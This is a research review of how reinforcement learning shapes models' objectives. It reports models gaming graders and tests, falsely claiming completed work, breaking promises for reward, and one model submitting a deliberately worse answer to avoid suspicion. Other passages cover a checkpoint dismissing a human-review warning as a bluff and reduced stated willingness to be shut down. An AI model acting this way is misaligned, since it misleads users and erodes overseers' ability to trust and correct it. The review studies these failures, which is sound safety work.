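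The researchers' measure is this shift, which they call the log-odds gap:

Δ = logit R(grader wants f, other wants not-f) − logit R(grader wants not-f, other wants f)

R is the share of answers that use style f, and logit R is ln(R / (1 − R)). A positive gap means the grader's preference prevailed. Log-odds are useful because a rate near 0% or 100% has little room to move. A rise from 50% to 60% multiplies the odds by 1.5, and so does a rise from 90% to about 93%.

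### A check on models with known loyalties

To test the method, Højmark and colleagues built three model organisms from OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, each trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. They told the model whom to please, kept the attempts in which it did so, rewrote its reasoning so that this goal looked like the model's own, and trained it on the results.

On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority for all three organisms. For example, when the grader and users disagreed about comprehensions, the organism trained to please the grader used them 81 percentage points more often when the grader preferred them than when users did. But on the other three sets of tasks, the organism trained to please users slightly favoured the grader.

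The researchers attribute this mostly to the organism. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned toward the grader, and when asked whom it served, this organism named its target least often (82% of the time, against 94% and 99% for the other two). However, in new situations where the authorities disagreed, it acted for its target 72% of the time, about as often as the others. The method itself may therefore also lean toward the grader, perhaps because the documents about graders are more convincing. Such a lean would matter less when comparing two versions of the same model, since it should affect both.

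### How o3 changed during training

The main comparison used four checkpoints of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. They came from a period of reinforcement learning aimed only at capabilities, before any safety training. The researchers made 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for every combination of style, pair of authorities and direction, and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks.

Averaged over all the tasks, the model's preference for the grader over every other authority grew during training, while its preferences among the other authorities changed much less. The increase was clear on short Python tasks, but on coding tasks built around an ethical dilemma, the estimated probability that the model's preference for the grader over users had grown was only 17%.

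A larger gap could mean that the grader had more influence on the model or that the other authority had less. The grader also gained influence relative to the fictional EU law, which was meant to have little influence from the start and so could not lose much. This suggests that the grader's own influence increased.

Coding style is harmless, so Højmark and colleagues repeated the experiment with honesty. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task no matter what, while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The model then had to promise a supervisor never to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its work.

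| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded task completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Changing what the model believed about the grader multiplied its odds of breaking a promise by about 2 in the early checkpoint and about 68 in the late one. A second test, in which the model could avoid trouble by falsifying a regulatory report, showed the same pattern.

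The late checkpoint was more honest than the early one when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. A developer who ran only tests that the models recognised as tests of honesty could therefore conclude that training had improved the model. The 87% was also close to the late checkpoint's rate before it had seen any of the documents, so believing that the grader rewarded completion changed its behaviour little. It kept its word when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty.

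In one example the researchers selected, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership regarded any lie as a failure. It considered admitting that it couldn't finish, reasoned that the unit tests would then fail, and made the promise intending to break it. The model could state what its developers wanted, but it acted on what it expected the grader to reward.

### Other explanations for the change

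The late checkpoint might remember the documents better. On ten of the task sets, it mentioned their content in about 11% of its longest pieces of reasoning, compared with about 1% for the early checkpoint. Højmark and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only answers in which the model had correctly recalled someone's preference. The gap still grew, but this check is weak because it kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers on each of those ten sets.

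A more serious problem is that the models' reasoning almost never mentioned anyone's preference except the grader's. A model that recalls only what the grader likes might take it for a general standard of good code and follow it for the user's sake. That would be belief transfer again, despite the experiment's design. The models could usually name both preferences when asked, but this doesn't show that they were considering the conflict as they wrote. The promise example is more convincing because the model did recall both preferences.

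The result also depends on the method. When the researchers stated the same conflicts in the prompt, both checkpoints favoured the grader, but the late one was no more consistent than the early one. They argue that the late checkpoint reasons more about being tested, which muddles the result, and that it follows instructions less well in general. Both explanations are plausible, but they argue against the prompt method partly because it doesn't show the increase they expected, and they accept that the prompt results fit either account. The evidence that reward-seeking grew therefore depends heavily on the synthetic documents, and it comes from a single training run.

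### Models trained to cheat

If the method measures reward-seeking, models that have learned to cheat should show more of it. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, supplied two such models, which had learned to edit the unit tests meant to check their work. In gpt-oss-120b, the average shift toward the grader's preferred choice between comprehensions and loops rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. In Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15. Redwood had separately judged that gpt-oss-120b learned to cheat more strongly than Kimi K2.5 did.

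The documents never mentioned the tricks the models had been trained on, so Højmark and colleagues conclude that the models learned a broad tendency to satisfy the grader. Yudelson and Ivanov, who also trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 to cheat, found only a set of tricks and a mild preference for using them. The two findings are compatible because a model can have a strong tendency to satisfy the grader and still put little effort into doing so. Following a grader's preference about loops takes a model no extra effort, whereas Yudelson and Ivanov observed how hard their models would look for a way to cheat.

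### A reward hint against a plain instruction

Researchers who studied the same o3 training run also built a much simpler test. In an example from *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, the shorter account by Højmark and colleagues, a user asked for a random odd number. The prompt also contained a stray block of metadata describing a grader that rewarded even numbers, and a late checkpoint answered 4.

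*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes many variations on this test. The late checkpoint consistently followed the hint more often than the early checkpoint or the released o3. It didn't follow the hint when the field was labelled as a cost or a loss, so it wasn't obeying whatever text it found. During training it became more responsive to related labels such as "score" and "grade". It also followed a hint written in Brainfuck, a programming language that is extremely hard to reason in, which it decoded entirely by reasoning.

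The late checkpoint still sometimes used the hint after being told that doing so would be misaligned, that the developers didn't want it, or that a human would review its reasoning if it disobeyed the user. In some cases it reasoned that the warning about human review was a bluff, since nobody could review so much data.

This is direct evidence that the late checkpoint could put an apparent reward above a clear request. It is weaker evidence of a general trend, because the hint was in the prompt. In five other tests, Højmark and colleagues revealed the grader's preference in the prompt or in the model's files, or asked the model whom it served. The early checkpoint scored higher on two, the late one scored higher on two, and they tied on the fifth.

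The released o3 had been through safety training, which probably explains its lower rate. One of the researchers doubted that this training had removed the underlying tendency, partly because when the released model ignored the hint, it often mentioned that it might be in an alignment test.

OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) reports similarly mixed results. "Metagaming" means reasoning about grading or oversight that isn't part of the task's scenario. On an impossible coding task, the share of attempts with metagaming barely fell between the late checkpoint and the released o3, from 62.1% to 58.3%. In a test where the model could falsify logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. But when high scores would stop the model from being deployed, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misbehaviour rose from 1.7%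 to 10.8%. The improvement on the log test could mean that o3 had learned to be honest for good reasons, or that it had stopped writing down its thoughts about graders.

### What a reward-seeking model might want

Højmark and colleagues warn that their measure doesn't show why a model cares about its grader. The model may want reward for its own sake, or it may want to avoid being modified so that it can pursue a different goal later. As long as a grader is present, both motives produce the same behaviour.

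Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* divides the possible motives more finely. It uses "fitness" for whatever helps a pattern of thinking survive training and influence the deployed model. An episode here means all the actions that share one reward.

| Motive | What the model is after | If developers openly offered it a high reward for misbehaving |
|---|---|---|
| Reward on the episode | A high score for the current attempt | It would probably accept, if it trusted the offer |
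| Return on the action | The reward that follows its current action | It would probably accept, if the reward followed that action |
| Influence in deployment | To be the model that developers put to work, even at the cost of reward | It would refuse, to avoid being found out |
| Scheming | A further goal that being deployed would help it achieve | It would refuse, for the same reason |
| A mixture of narrower drives | Many separate things that together score well | It would depend on the drives |

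The first two motives are identical when a model receives a single reward at the end, as is usual for language models. They differ when training gives different steps different rewards. An agent that cares only about its current action might then sacrifice the rest of the attempt, but it would struggle to carry out a long plan against its developers.

Redwood argues that a model that seeks reward or influence is at least as plausible a result of training as a schemer. A schemer has to remember that it pursues reward only as a means to something else. This extra reasoning may fade if it is never needed in training. But developers who keep training against visible reward-seeking might end up with a model that secretly seeks influence. Even a model that mostly seeks reward could also have a small long-term ambition, which would matter most when it thought nobody was checking.

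A commenter on the toy environment argued that only a model interested in immediate reward would follow such an obvious hint, since a schemer would see that following it would reveal its scheming. A researcher disagreed, replying that the late checkpoint had never been trained to seem well behaved and could reasonably have expected developers to release it anyway. The researcher concluded of the model's motive that "we can't tell what it is". This seems the safer conclusion, because the same reply to a hint can come from several motives. The researcher did think, however, that this particular model was too limited to be pursuing a hidden long-term plan.

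### Signs of graders inside newer models

Højmark and colleagues also summarise Anthropic's reports on its newer models. In about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor that reads the model's internal activity found signs of reasoning about a grader, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it. Early snapshots of Opus 4.8 did write out such reasoning, and tailored their answers to what a grader would probably check.

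The evidence on Claude Fable 5 is stronger. Its internal activity differed between training environments that were easy to exploit and those that were hard to, and the difference grew during training. When the researchers suppressed its internal representation of a grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward. This suggests the model used the representation to score well, though interfering with a network's activity can also worsen its performance in general.

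Digital Applied (2026), a company that summarised the system card, puts hidden awareness of grading at about 24% in coding environments that were especially easy to exploit. In about 6% of episodes the model tried to take advantage of it. This mainly affected how the model presented its work, such as adding caveats, and not the code itself. In real use the figure was about 3%. The lower figure in real use is reassuring if it means that the model thinks about graders mainly when one exists, but it also means that behaviour in training is an imperfect guide to behaviour with users.

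Other models show related signs. Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, once gained access to the correct answers without permission and deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being evaluated significantly more often than earlier models did. It reported no new concerning alignment properties for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026. That is a judgement of overall risk, so it doesn't rule out that the model thinks about graders as often as earlier models did. The evaluation group METR reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to extract information about hidden tests.

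Most of these findings concern awareness of graders, and a model can be aware of a grader without working for it. For example, it could notice that a test is exploitable and decide not to exploit it. Only the experiment that suppressed the grader representation in Fable 5 directly links this awareness to a model's behavior.

### A goal or a habit of guessing

The results could come from a trained goal of satisfying the grader, or from a trained habit of asking what a task is really checking. That habit would be useful even with an excellent grader, because instructions leave out a lot. OpenAI found that o3 reasoned more about reward as training went on, although successful reward hacking stayed very rare, so the model didn't need a grader that rewarded cheating to learn to think about graders.

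It helps to divide the grader's influence into two parts:

influence of the grader ≈ how often the model thinks of the grader × how much the grader's wishes count when it does

A habit of guessing raises the first part, and a goal of satisfying the grader raises the second. The first part clearly rose in o3, whose reasoning mentioned the grader more often as training went on. The evidence that the second part rose is the few answers that correctly recalled the documents and the late checkpoint's willingness to break promises.

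Some of the behaviour looks like a habit that has spread to situations where it makes no sense. When the researchers asked the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b a simple question about what users prefer, it failed to answer in 23 of 96 cases and instead looked for a code repository, a web page or hidden instructions that didn't exist. o3 also sometimes guessed wrong about what a task rewarded. OpenAI notes that a model can correctly recognise an alignment test and still conclude that the test rewards following harmful instructions.

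Habit alone explains the promise experiment less well. The late checkpoint's behaviour changed in different directions depending on what it believed the grader rewarded, and on a matter far more serious than punctuation. In the terms used for the invoicing program, the checkpoint's effective objective seems to have included something like "do whatever this task's grader will accept". That gives some support to Christiano, who expected capable models to learn to aim at reward, over Turner, who expected ordinary training not to produce this. But Turner had in mind a model that reliably chooses reward over finishing the task. In the promise experiment, the grader that rewarded dishonesty also rewarded completion, and the late checkpoint did not always follow the hint about odd and even numbers.

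Redwood also describes a possibility between a goal and a habit, in which a model sincerely wants to help users but training has led it to believe that they want whatever earns reward. Such a model would behave almost exactly like a reward-seeker until someone convinced it that the user wanted something else. The late o3 checkpoint seems to be evidence against this, since it sometimes followed the hint despite warnings in the prompt not to. But it often reasoned that its developers secretly wanted to see whether it was cunning enough. A model that reasons this well about what people might really mean can explain away even a direct instruction, so telling it what the user wants may not be enough to correct the mistake.

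## What training teaches about priorities and when to stop

A model that understands the user's request and tries to fulfil it can still fail the user. It can misjudge which of the user's other requirements matter most, for example by putting a quick repair ahead of keeping the file format unchanged. It can also stop at the wrong point, submitting a repair when it should have checked its work again or admitted that it couldn't fix the problem.

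### How sure a model should be before it submits

Suppose a grader gives 1 point for a correct repair and 0 for either a wrong repair or an admission of failure. If a repair has probability p of being right, submitting it scores p on average, while admitting failure scores 0. Submitting therefore never scores worse than admitting failure, even when p is 1%.

The user has more to lose. A correct repair of the invoicing program is worth 1, but a wrong one sends out bad bills and costs 9. To the user, a submission is worth

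p − 9(1 − p) = 10p − 9

which is positive only when p is above 90%. In general, if a wrong answer costs L, the threshold is L / (1 + L).

Better reasoning raises p but leaves the grader's threshold at zero. Suppose half the user's jobs are easy and half are hard, and the model gets 95% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones right. If it submits everything, the user loses 1.75 per job on average. If it submits only the easy ones, the user gains 0.25. If better reasoning raises the two rates to 99% and 80%, submitting everything still loses the user 0.05 per job, while submitting only the easy ones gains 0.45. If reasoning raised every job above 90%, the threshold would no longer matter, at least until the user handed over harder jobs. Longer reasoning may not raise p at all when a question depends on knowing a fact, as *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive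 Tasks Yet* (2025) found.

This grader also rewards checking too little. If a repair is 80% likely to be right, and a test would always expose a wrong one but the model couldn't then fix it, the average reward is 0.8 with or without the test. Training therefore gives the model no reason to run it. For the user, though, the test raises the average value of the work from −1 to 0.8, because the model can admit failure instead of submitting a bad repair.

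In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) blame this kind of scoring for many of language models' confident falsehoods. They show that when a correct answer scores 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0, saying "I don't know" is never the best response, whatever the model believes. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, including SWE-bench, score answers this way. Search and reasoning don't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still scores better on average whenever they fail to produce a confident answer.

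The proof describes a model that maximises its score, so it applies to real models only to the extent that developers train or select them using such scores. R1-Zero's reward, which covered only correctness and format, fits the description well.

### Stating the penalty and training on it

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the confidence threshold in the prompt, for example by telling the model to answer only if it is more than 90% confident because a mistake loses 9 points. If a model that reasons well took its standards from the prompt, this instruction should be enough.

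Warnings about penalties for wrong answers had almost no effect on the models of 2025. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, warned 11 leading models that they would lose from 1 to 100 points for a wrong answer. On mathematical, medical and scientific questions, the models typically declined to answer less than 1% of the time, and their error rates hardly changed. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, likewise found that models almost never declined to answer under extreme penalties.

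Some models respond to a stated threshold, but not enough. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) describes a later test by Kalai and colleagues in which four leading models declined to answer more often as the threshold rose. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four would still have scored better by never answering.

In Moon's own experiments on 12 versions of four small open models, the wording of the prompt made the models more willing to decline without making them use the threshold it stated. With the threshold at 75%, adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised the share of questions the models declined from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% then changed that share by less than one point. The share was already too high to rise much, but without the extra line, the higher threshold made the models decline slightly less. Even when Moon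 told the models how likely their answer was to be right, so that they only had to compare two numbers, the threshold made little difference.

A model can have a confidence threshold for answering without being given one. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or decline when its confidence was about 77%.

Changing the reward works much better than stating a penalty. Mohamadi and colleagues trained copies of a model with 4 billion weights on competition mathematics, with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a negative number for a wrong answer. The last column of the table uses the invoicing user's stakes, a gain of 1 for a right answer and a loss of 9 for a wrong one.

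| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | No answer | Average value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | About 0% | −0.14 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | About 6% | +0.31 |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.75% | 34.4% | +0.38 |

Even the mild penalty recovers most of the value while losing only one right answer in a hundred. The penalty was the main difference between these copies, so the training reward very probably caused the change. But a penalty can be too harsh. On logic puzzles, a smaller model trained with a penalty of 20 stopped answering altogether.

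The copies learned a fixed degree of caution. When Mohamadi and colleagues trained a single model to read the penalty from its prompt, it responded in the right direction but only weakly. Moon trained a model on thresholds of 50% and 90%, then tested it at 30%, which should have produced more answers. The model answered 17% of the questions at 30%, compared with 31% at 50%. At a threshold of 75%, it answered 1% of the questions, but more than 90% when the prompt also asked for a short reply. A version trained on four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, so training on more thresholds may solve part of the problem.

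### Overthinking and giving up early

*DyCon* (2026) found that in several reasoning models, the correct answer typically appears well before the reasoning ends. The extra reasoning wastes tokens, but it harms the user only if it leads the model to abandon that answer.

Models seem rarely to lose a correct answer by reasoning further. In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) took 379 points at which a small model would have answered a mathematics problem correctly if stopped, and let it continue four times from each. All four continuations kept the right answer from 348 of those points. Continuing lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average, and a few problems accounted for most of the losses.

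Another reason accuracy often appears to fall with length is that easy problems finish first. Among the unfinished runs of a model with 7 billion weights, accuracy fell by 4.4 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. The runs that continued through that range improved by 20.0 points, but the runs that finished, most of them correct, dropped out of the average and lowered it by 24.4 points. The decline came from the difficulty of the remaining problems, not from a bad stopping rule. A rule that knew the answers and stopped every run at its best moment would have raised accuracy by only 2.5 points, though it would have used 39% fewer tokens.

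Zhou and colleagues also found good evidence that a model can correct errors in its own reasoning. They inserted a false correction into the smaller model's reasoning at 90 points where it had the right answer. The model was right 32.2% of the time when it had to answer immediately, but 93.6% of the time when it could continue reasoning.

Models can also abandon a promising approach too soon, which researchers call "underthinking". *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) describes a study in which models on hard benchmarks used 225% more tokens and switched approach 418% more often in wrong answers than in right ones. Hard problems could cause both the switching and the mistakes, so this doesn't show that training taught the models to give up. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) cites more direct evidence from controlled studies, in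 which training on short interactions caused agents to stop early even when they had room to continue.

### Tasks on which longer reasoning does worse

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks to provoke inverse scaling, in which accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer. One prompt mentioned an apple and an orange, included as many as five irrelevant mathematical statements, and asked how many fruits there were. Claude Opus 4 was nearly always right when it reasoned little, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% when it reasoned at length. The researchers also took five answers to each question and ranked them by length. With five irrelevant statements in the prompt, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% among the shortest answers to 30% among the longest.

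Difficulty can't explain this, because the question is trivial however many distractions surround it. The distractions came from the prompt, but o3 resisted them better than the other two models, so training probably matters too. A variation on the task supports this. When the researchers phrased a trivial question like a famous paradox, the models recognised the paradox and tried to apply its complicated solution. o3 did better when more distractions made the paradox harder to recognise. Gema and colleagues suspect that training rewarded models for recognising known problems, but they didn't test this by varying the training.

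In one of these failures, the longer Opus 4 reasoned when predicting students' grades, the less it relied on hours of study, the best predictor, and the more it relied on sleep and stress. Adding examples of students with their grades to the prompt largely solved the problem, which suggests that the model had lacked information about which factors mattered.

Longer reasoning can also change the priorities a model states. Claude Sonnet 4's stated willingness to be turned off fell from 60% to 47% as its reasoning budget grew, while o3's rose from 72% to 76%. Both models were asked the same questions, so the difference presumably came from how the companies had trained them. Most of the other safety questions showed no clear trend, and performance on standard arithmetic benchmarks did not get worse with longer reasoning, so the effect seems to depend on the kind of task.

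### Limits and penalties on length

Developers can also stop the reasoning from outside. In one of Zhou and colleagues' tests, a limit of 4,096 tokens cut off 44% of the runs, and a limit of 16,384 cut off 11%. We can learn little about the model's own stopping rule from a run cut off this way, and the problem was probably one of the harder ones. More elaborate methods use the model's confidence or its provisional answers to decide when to stop, as *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) explains. Zhou and colleagues tried 44 practical rules on the smaller model, and none improved its accuracy while using fewer tokens.

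A limit on reasoning length can still help a model that loses focus. On logic puzzles, Gema and colleagues found that accuracy fell more consistently as reasoning grew longer when models chose how long to reason than when the prompt gave them a budget. In the longest attempts, models tended to test every possibility and doubt sound deductions.

Another method is to subtract a penalty for length from the reward during training, which changes the model's own rule for when to stop. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) reports a small benefit in models that answer questions about sound. Training with a penalty for overthinking raised their best accuracy from 76.5% to 77.1%, with only 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning.

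A penalty on time can work against a user with a lot to lose. Suppose another check of the invoicing program would raise the chance of a correct repair by one percentage point and add a time penalty of 0.02. The expected reward from the grader for a correct repair rises by only 0.01, less than the penalty, so training favours stopping. The user's expected value rises by 0.10, five times the penalty.

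### Cheating after an instruction not to

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) gives evidence that models can rank a high score above a clear instruction. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program, but it instead searched the grader's memory for the correct answer and returned that. METR asked o3 ten times whether this plan fitted the user's intention, and all ten answers were no.

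METR then gave o3 another task, making a script run faster, and varied the instructions added to it. It ran each version 20 times and counted how often o3's first response described a plan to cheat.

| Added instruction | Planned to cheat |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer probably intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| Take no shortcuts, because the result will help Alzheimer's research | 70% |

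The difference between 80% and 70% is only two runs, so METR's figures can't rule out a small benefit from the last two instructions, but they do show that a plain request isn't enough.

METR suspects training caused the cheating, because its tests resemble the environments in which reinforcement learning rewards high scores. o3 cheated in 30.4% of runs on a set of research tasks where it could often see the scoring code, compared with 0.7% on a broader set. METR thinks seeing the code may have given o3 the idea, but the research tasks may also have been harder. o3 may also have treated the tests as a game in which unusual solutions were welcome, though its answers about the user's intention are evidence against that in at least some tasks.

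The problem persists in more capable models. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same agent software. Counting cheating as failure, METR estimated that the model could complete half of the tasks that take people about 11 hours. The estimate rose to over 270 hours when cheating counted as success. METR points out that the wording of prompts and tasks also affects how often models cheat, and this evaluation didn't separate that effect from the effect of training.

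Instructions sometimes change an agent's priorities. In the trading experiments, a more emphatic prompt greatly reduced drift from the assigned goal. But the pressure to drift in those experiments came from messages in the context, whereas training had probably rewarded o3 for similar shortcuts.

### False claims of completion

Users usually learn what an agent did from the agent's own report. Smyth and colleagues asked 12 recent models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to review sets of files that fitted easily within their context. The agents failed to open every file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs, even though seeing one distinctive line of a file counted as opening it. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the report was misleading because the agent either claimed a full review or didn't mention the unopened files. In runs where the agent falsely claimed a full review, it missed 58.2% of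 the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32.4% in runs where it opened every file.

A simple calculation shows how a grader could teach this. Suppose the grader reads only the report, and gives 1 for a claim of complete work and 0 for an admission that some is missing. Finishing the review adds a length penalty of 0.1, and the grader catches 5% of false claims and gives them 0. An honest full review then scores 0.90, a false claim scores 0.95 on average, and an honest admission scores 0. The false claim's advantage grows with the length of the job, because finishing a longer job brings a larger penalty.

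Smyth and colleagues think training probably rewards models for appearing to finish their work, but they didn't test this. With the same tasks and requests, the share of incomplete runs with misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna, so the request alone can't explain the behaviour. The software also varied, though, because most of the models ran in their own company's. The researchers designed the tasks to make thorough reading tedious, so the rates don't apply to agents' work in general.

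The problem also occurs in ordinary work. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from real programming sessions and found that 37% contained at least one false or unsupported claim. In a separate collection of claims that agents had retracted when challenged, 69% overstated success. One agent said it had fixed a database, but its new code discarded every command it was supposed to run. This looks like an honest mistake made worse by a failure to check, so not every false report shows that an agent put appearances above the user's needs.

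*AgentSWE* (2026), which had coding agents build and improve other agents, found nine final reports that the records contradicted, and all nine claimed completion. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. If the agents were only careless, some should have understated their success. The numbers are small, and reports that admit falling short leave less to contradict, but the errors were the kind that a grader judging by appearances would reward.

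Smyth and colleagues also tested an instruction requiring agents to hand parts of the review to subagents. With this instruction, agents more often opened every file, but their reports were no more honest. When agents still left a review incomplete, they failed to disclose the gap in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model.

According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI reduced o3's false claims by training it on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. Yet the later GPT-5.6 models gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. Perhaps the habit of admitting failure on impossible tasks didn't carry over to tasks that are possible but tedious. Similarly, Moon's model lost its trained caution when the prompt also asked for a short reply.

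A grader could compare the report with the agent's recorded actions, so that false claims would no longer raise the agent's score. Yang and colleagues built a detector that does this, using GPT-6 Astra, but didn't train an agent with it. The detector scored 93% on a measure that counts both missed problems and false alarms. METR warns that penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating could also teach it to cheat in ways the monitor misses, and prefers to use such monitors to find and fix flaws in the grader.

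## Experiments that could separate trained objectives from prompt goals

A model's choices show which objective it is following only in situations where the possible objectives would lead to different choices, so researchers have to find or build such situations.

### Finding the nearest candidate

Wu and colleagues give a rule for how sharp the conflict must be. The experimenter lists some candidate policies, chooses test situations, and measures the distance between two policies π and μ as

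d(π, μ) = Σᵢ wᵢ · TV(π, μ in situation i)

where TV is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one policy's choices into the other's, and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. Suppose the model is within ε of one candidate, and every two candidates are at least Δ apart. Any other candidate is then at least Δ − ε from the model, so the first is the only nearest one whenever

Δ > 2ε

If each measured distance is off by at most ζ, the experimenter still picks the right candidate whenever Δ > 2ε + 2ζ.

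The small transformer that Wu and colleagues trained on outcomes was 0.043 from the optimal planner, so any rival has to be more than 0.086 from that planner. The short-sighted planner is at least 0.196 from it, because a model trained to imitate the optimal planner was 0.018 from the optimal planner and 0.214 from the short-sighted one. That leaves room for measurement errors of up to 0.055.

Another candidate, a planner that looks two calls ahead, is closer to the optimal planner. The imitating model was 0.075 from this two-call planner, which puts the two planners between 0.057 and 0.093 apart. Even if they are 0.093 apart, a measurement error of 0.004 would remove the guarantee. The outcome-trained model still measured closer to the optimal planner (0.043) than to the two-call planner (0.081), but that result isn't guaranteed by the rule. Wu and colleagues don't claim that it is, since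 they chose situations where at least one pair of candidates disagreed, which doesn't ensure that every pair is far apart on average.

The rule picks the best candidate on the list. If the model prefers repairs that look finished, but the list contains only "correct" and "passes the tests", the rule will still pick one of those two. The result also does not show what happens inside the network, because different internal procedures can produce the same choices.

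Researchers can partly automate the search for candidates. Chen and colleagues focus on the answers that the current list of candidates explains worst and ask a language model what the list is missing. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, had a model compare answers that earned different rewards and propose eight descriptions of what the reward favoured. They kept the description that most improved an untrained model's reward when added to the prompt. Both methods describe the reward, but not what the model has learned from it.

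### What each design changes

| What the experimenter changes | What stays the same | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward | Starting model, tasks and prompts | The reward may change abilities as well as preferences |
| Prompt goal | Weights and tasks | The model may misread the prompt or suspect a test |
| Beliefs about the grader | Tasks and prompts | The model may assume that users share the grader's wishes |
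| Reasoning budget | Weights and prompt | More reasoning also makes the model more able |
| Stopping rule | Weights, prompt and the reasoning so far | A model may answer oddly when cut off |
| Reasoning text, moved between checkpoints | The task and the checkpoint that answers | The text may already contain the answer |
| Internal activity | Weights, prompt and text | Interference may damage the model in general |

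Changing the training reward is the most direct way to measure training's influence. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this with agents from over 100 training pipelines, testing each in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. It examines whether someone who knows how an agent was trained can predict what it will pursue in a new environment.

Yan and Hewitt took three open models that reason in text and trained copies of each on identical prompts, using a reward that either matched the prompt or contradicted it. In one task, the prompt set a word limit, and the model earned the contradictory reward only by exceeding it. In another, the model scored two answers that people had liked equally, and the reward favoured the one from Google's Gemini. In the third, a program earned the reward only if it passed some of its tests and failed others.

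After training on the contradictory rewards, the models went against the stated intent 87% of the time on average, compared with 5% for the other models. On the word-limit task, all three exceeded the limit every time. Models that never saw the limit, in training or afterward, exceeded it 89% of the time, so stating it did not reduce violations.

This is strong evidence that training can override a plain prompt goal in a model that reasons. But the test prompts were the same kind as the training prompts, so the models had learned to disregard this kind of instruction. The result doesn't show what they would do with a new goal, or with more time to think.

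The experiment also shows that reading a model's reasoning isn't enough to catch violations. On the word-limit task, models wrote mainly about staying within the limit, then produced answers up to three times the limit. Across all tasks, a second model that read the reasoning flagged only 18% of the violations.

### Moving reasoning from one checkpoint to another

The weights influence both the reasoning a model writes and what it does with that reasoning. An experimenter can separate these two effects by having one checkpoint write the reasoning and another finish the task.

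Suppose a model trained to prefer fast programs chooses them 80% of the time, and a model trained to prefer small changes chooses fast programs 20% of the time. An experimenter then gives the second model reasoning written by the first. If the second model now chooses fast programs 75% of the time, most of the trained preference is in the text. If it chooses them only 25% of the time, the preference is mainly in how the weights use the text.

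Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, swapped written reasoning on addition problems between three checkpoints of the open model Olmo-3. The checkpoints followed successive stages of training: imitating examples, learning from preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning. Reasoning from the last checkpoint made all three more accurate than reasoning from either of the others. Given the same reasoning, the three did about equally well. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to have improved the reasoning the model wrote more than its ability to use reasoning it was given. However, Dalton measured accuracy, not the models' preferences, and the training stages differed in their data as well as their objectives.

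Yan and Hewitt came closer to testing objectives. They took reasoning from models that had learned to violate the prompt and gave it to the original, untrained models. On the word-limit task, the original model exceeded the limit about as often when given reasoning that only listed many topics to cover as when given reasoning that openly mentioned the reward for length. Text can therefore convey a trained objective without stating it. In the coding task, some of the trained models' reasoning had shrunk to phrases such as "Output code", and the original model sometimes replaced the reasoning it received with its own. The trained objective in that task must have been mostly in the weights.

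In the two-answer scoring task, the reasoning often ended with the scores, and the original model copied them. In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much this kind of copying matters. They cut reasoning from three stronger models into ten parts and gave four weaker models increasing amounts of it. On competition mathematics, when the weaker models had to answer immediately, 94.5% of their first correct answers came only after the text had stated the answer, but when they could continue reasoning, 88% came before the text stated it.

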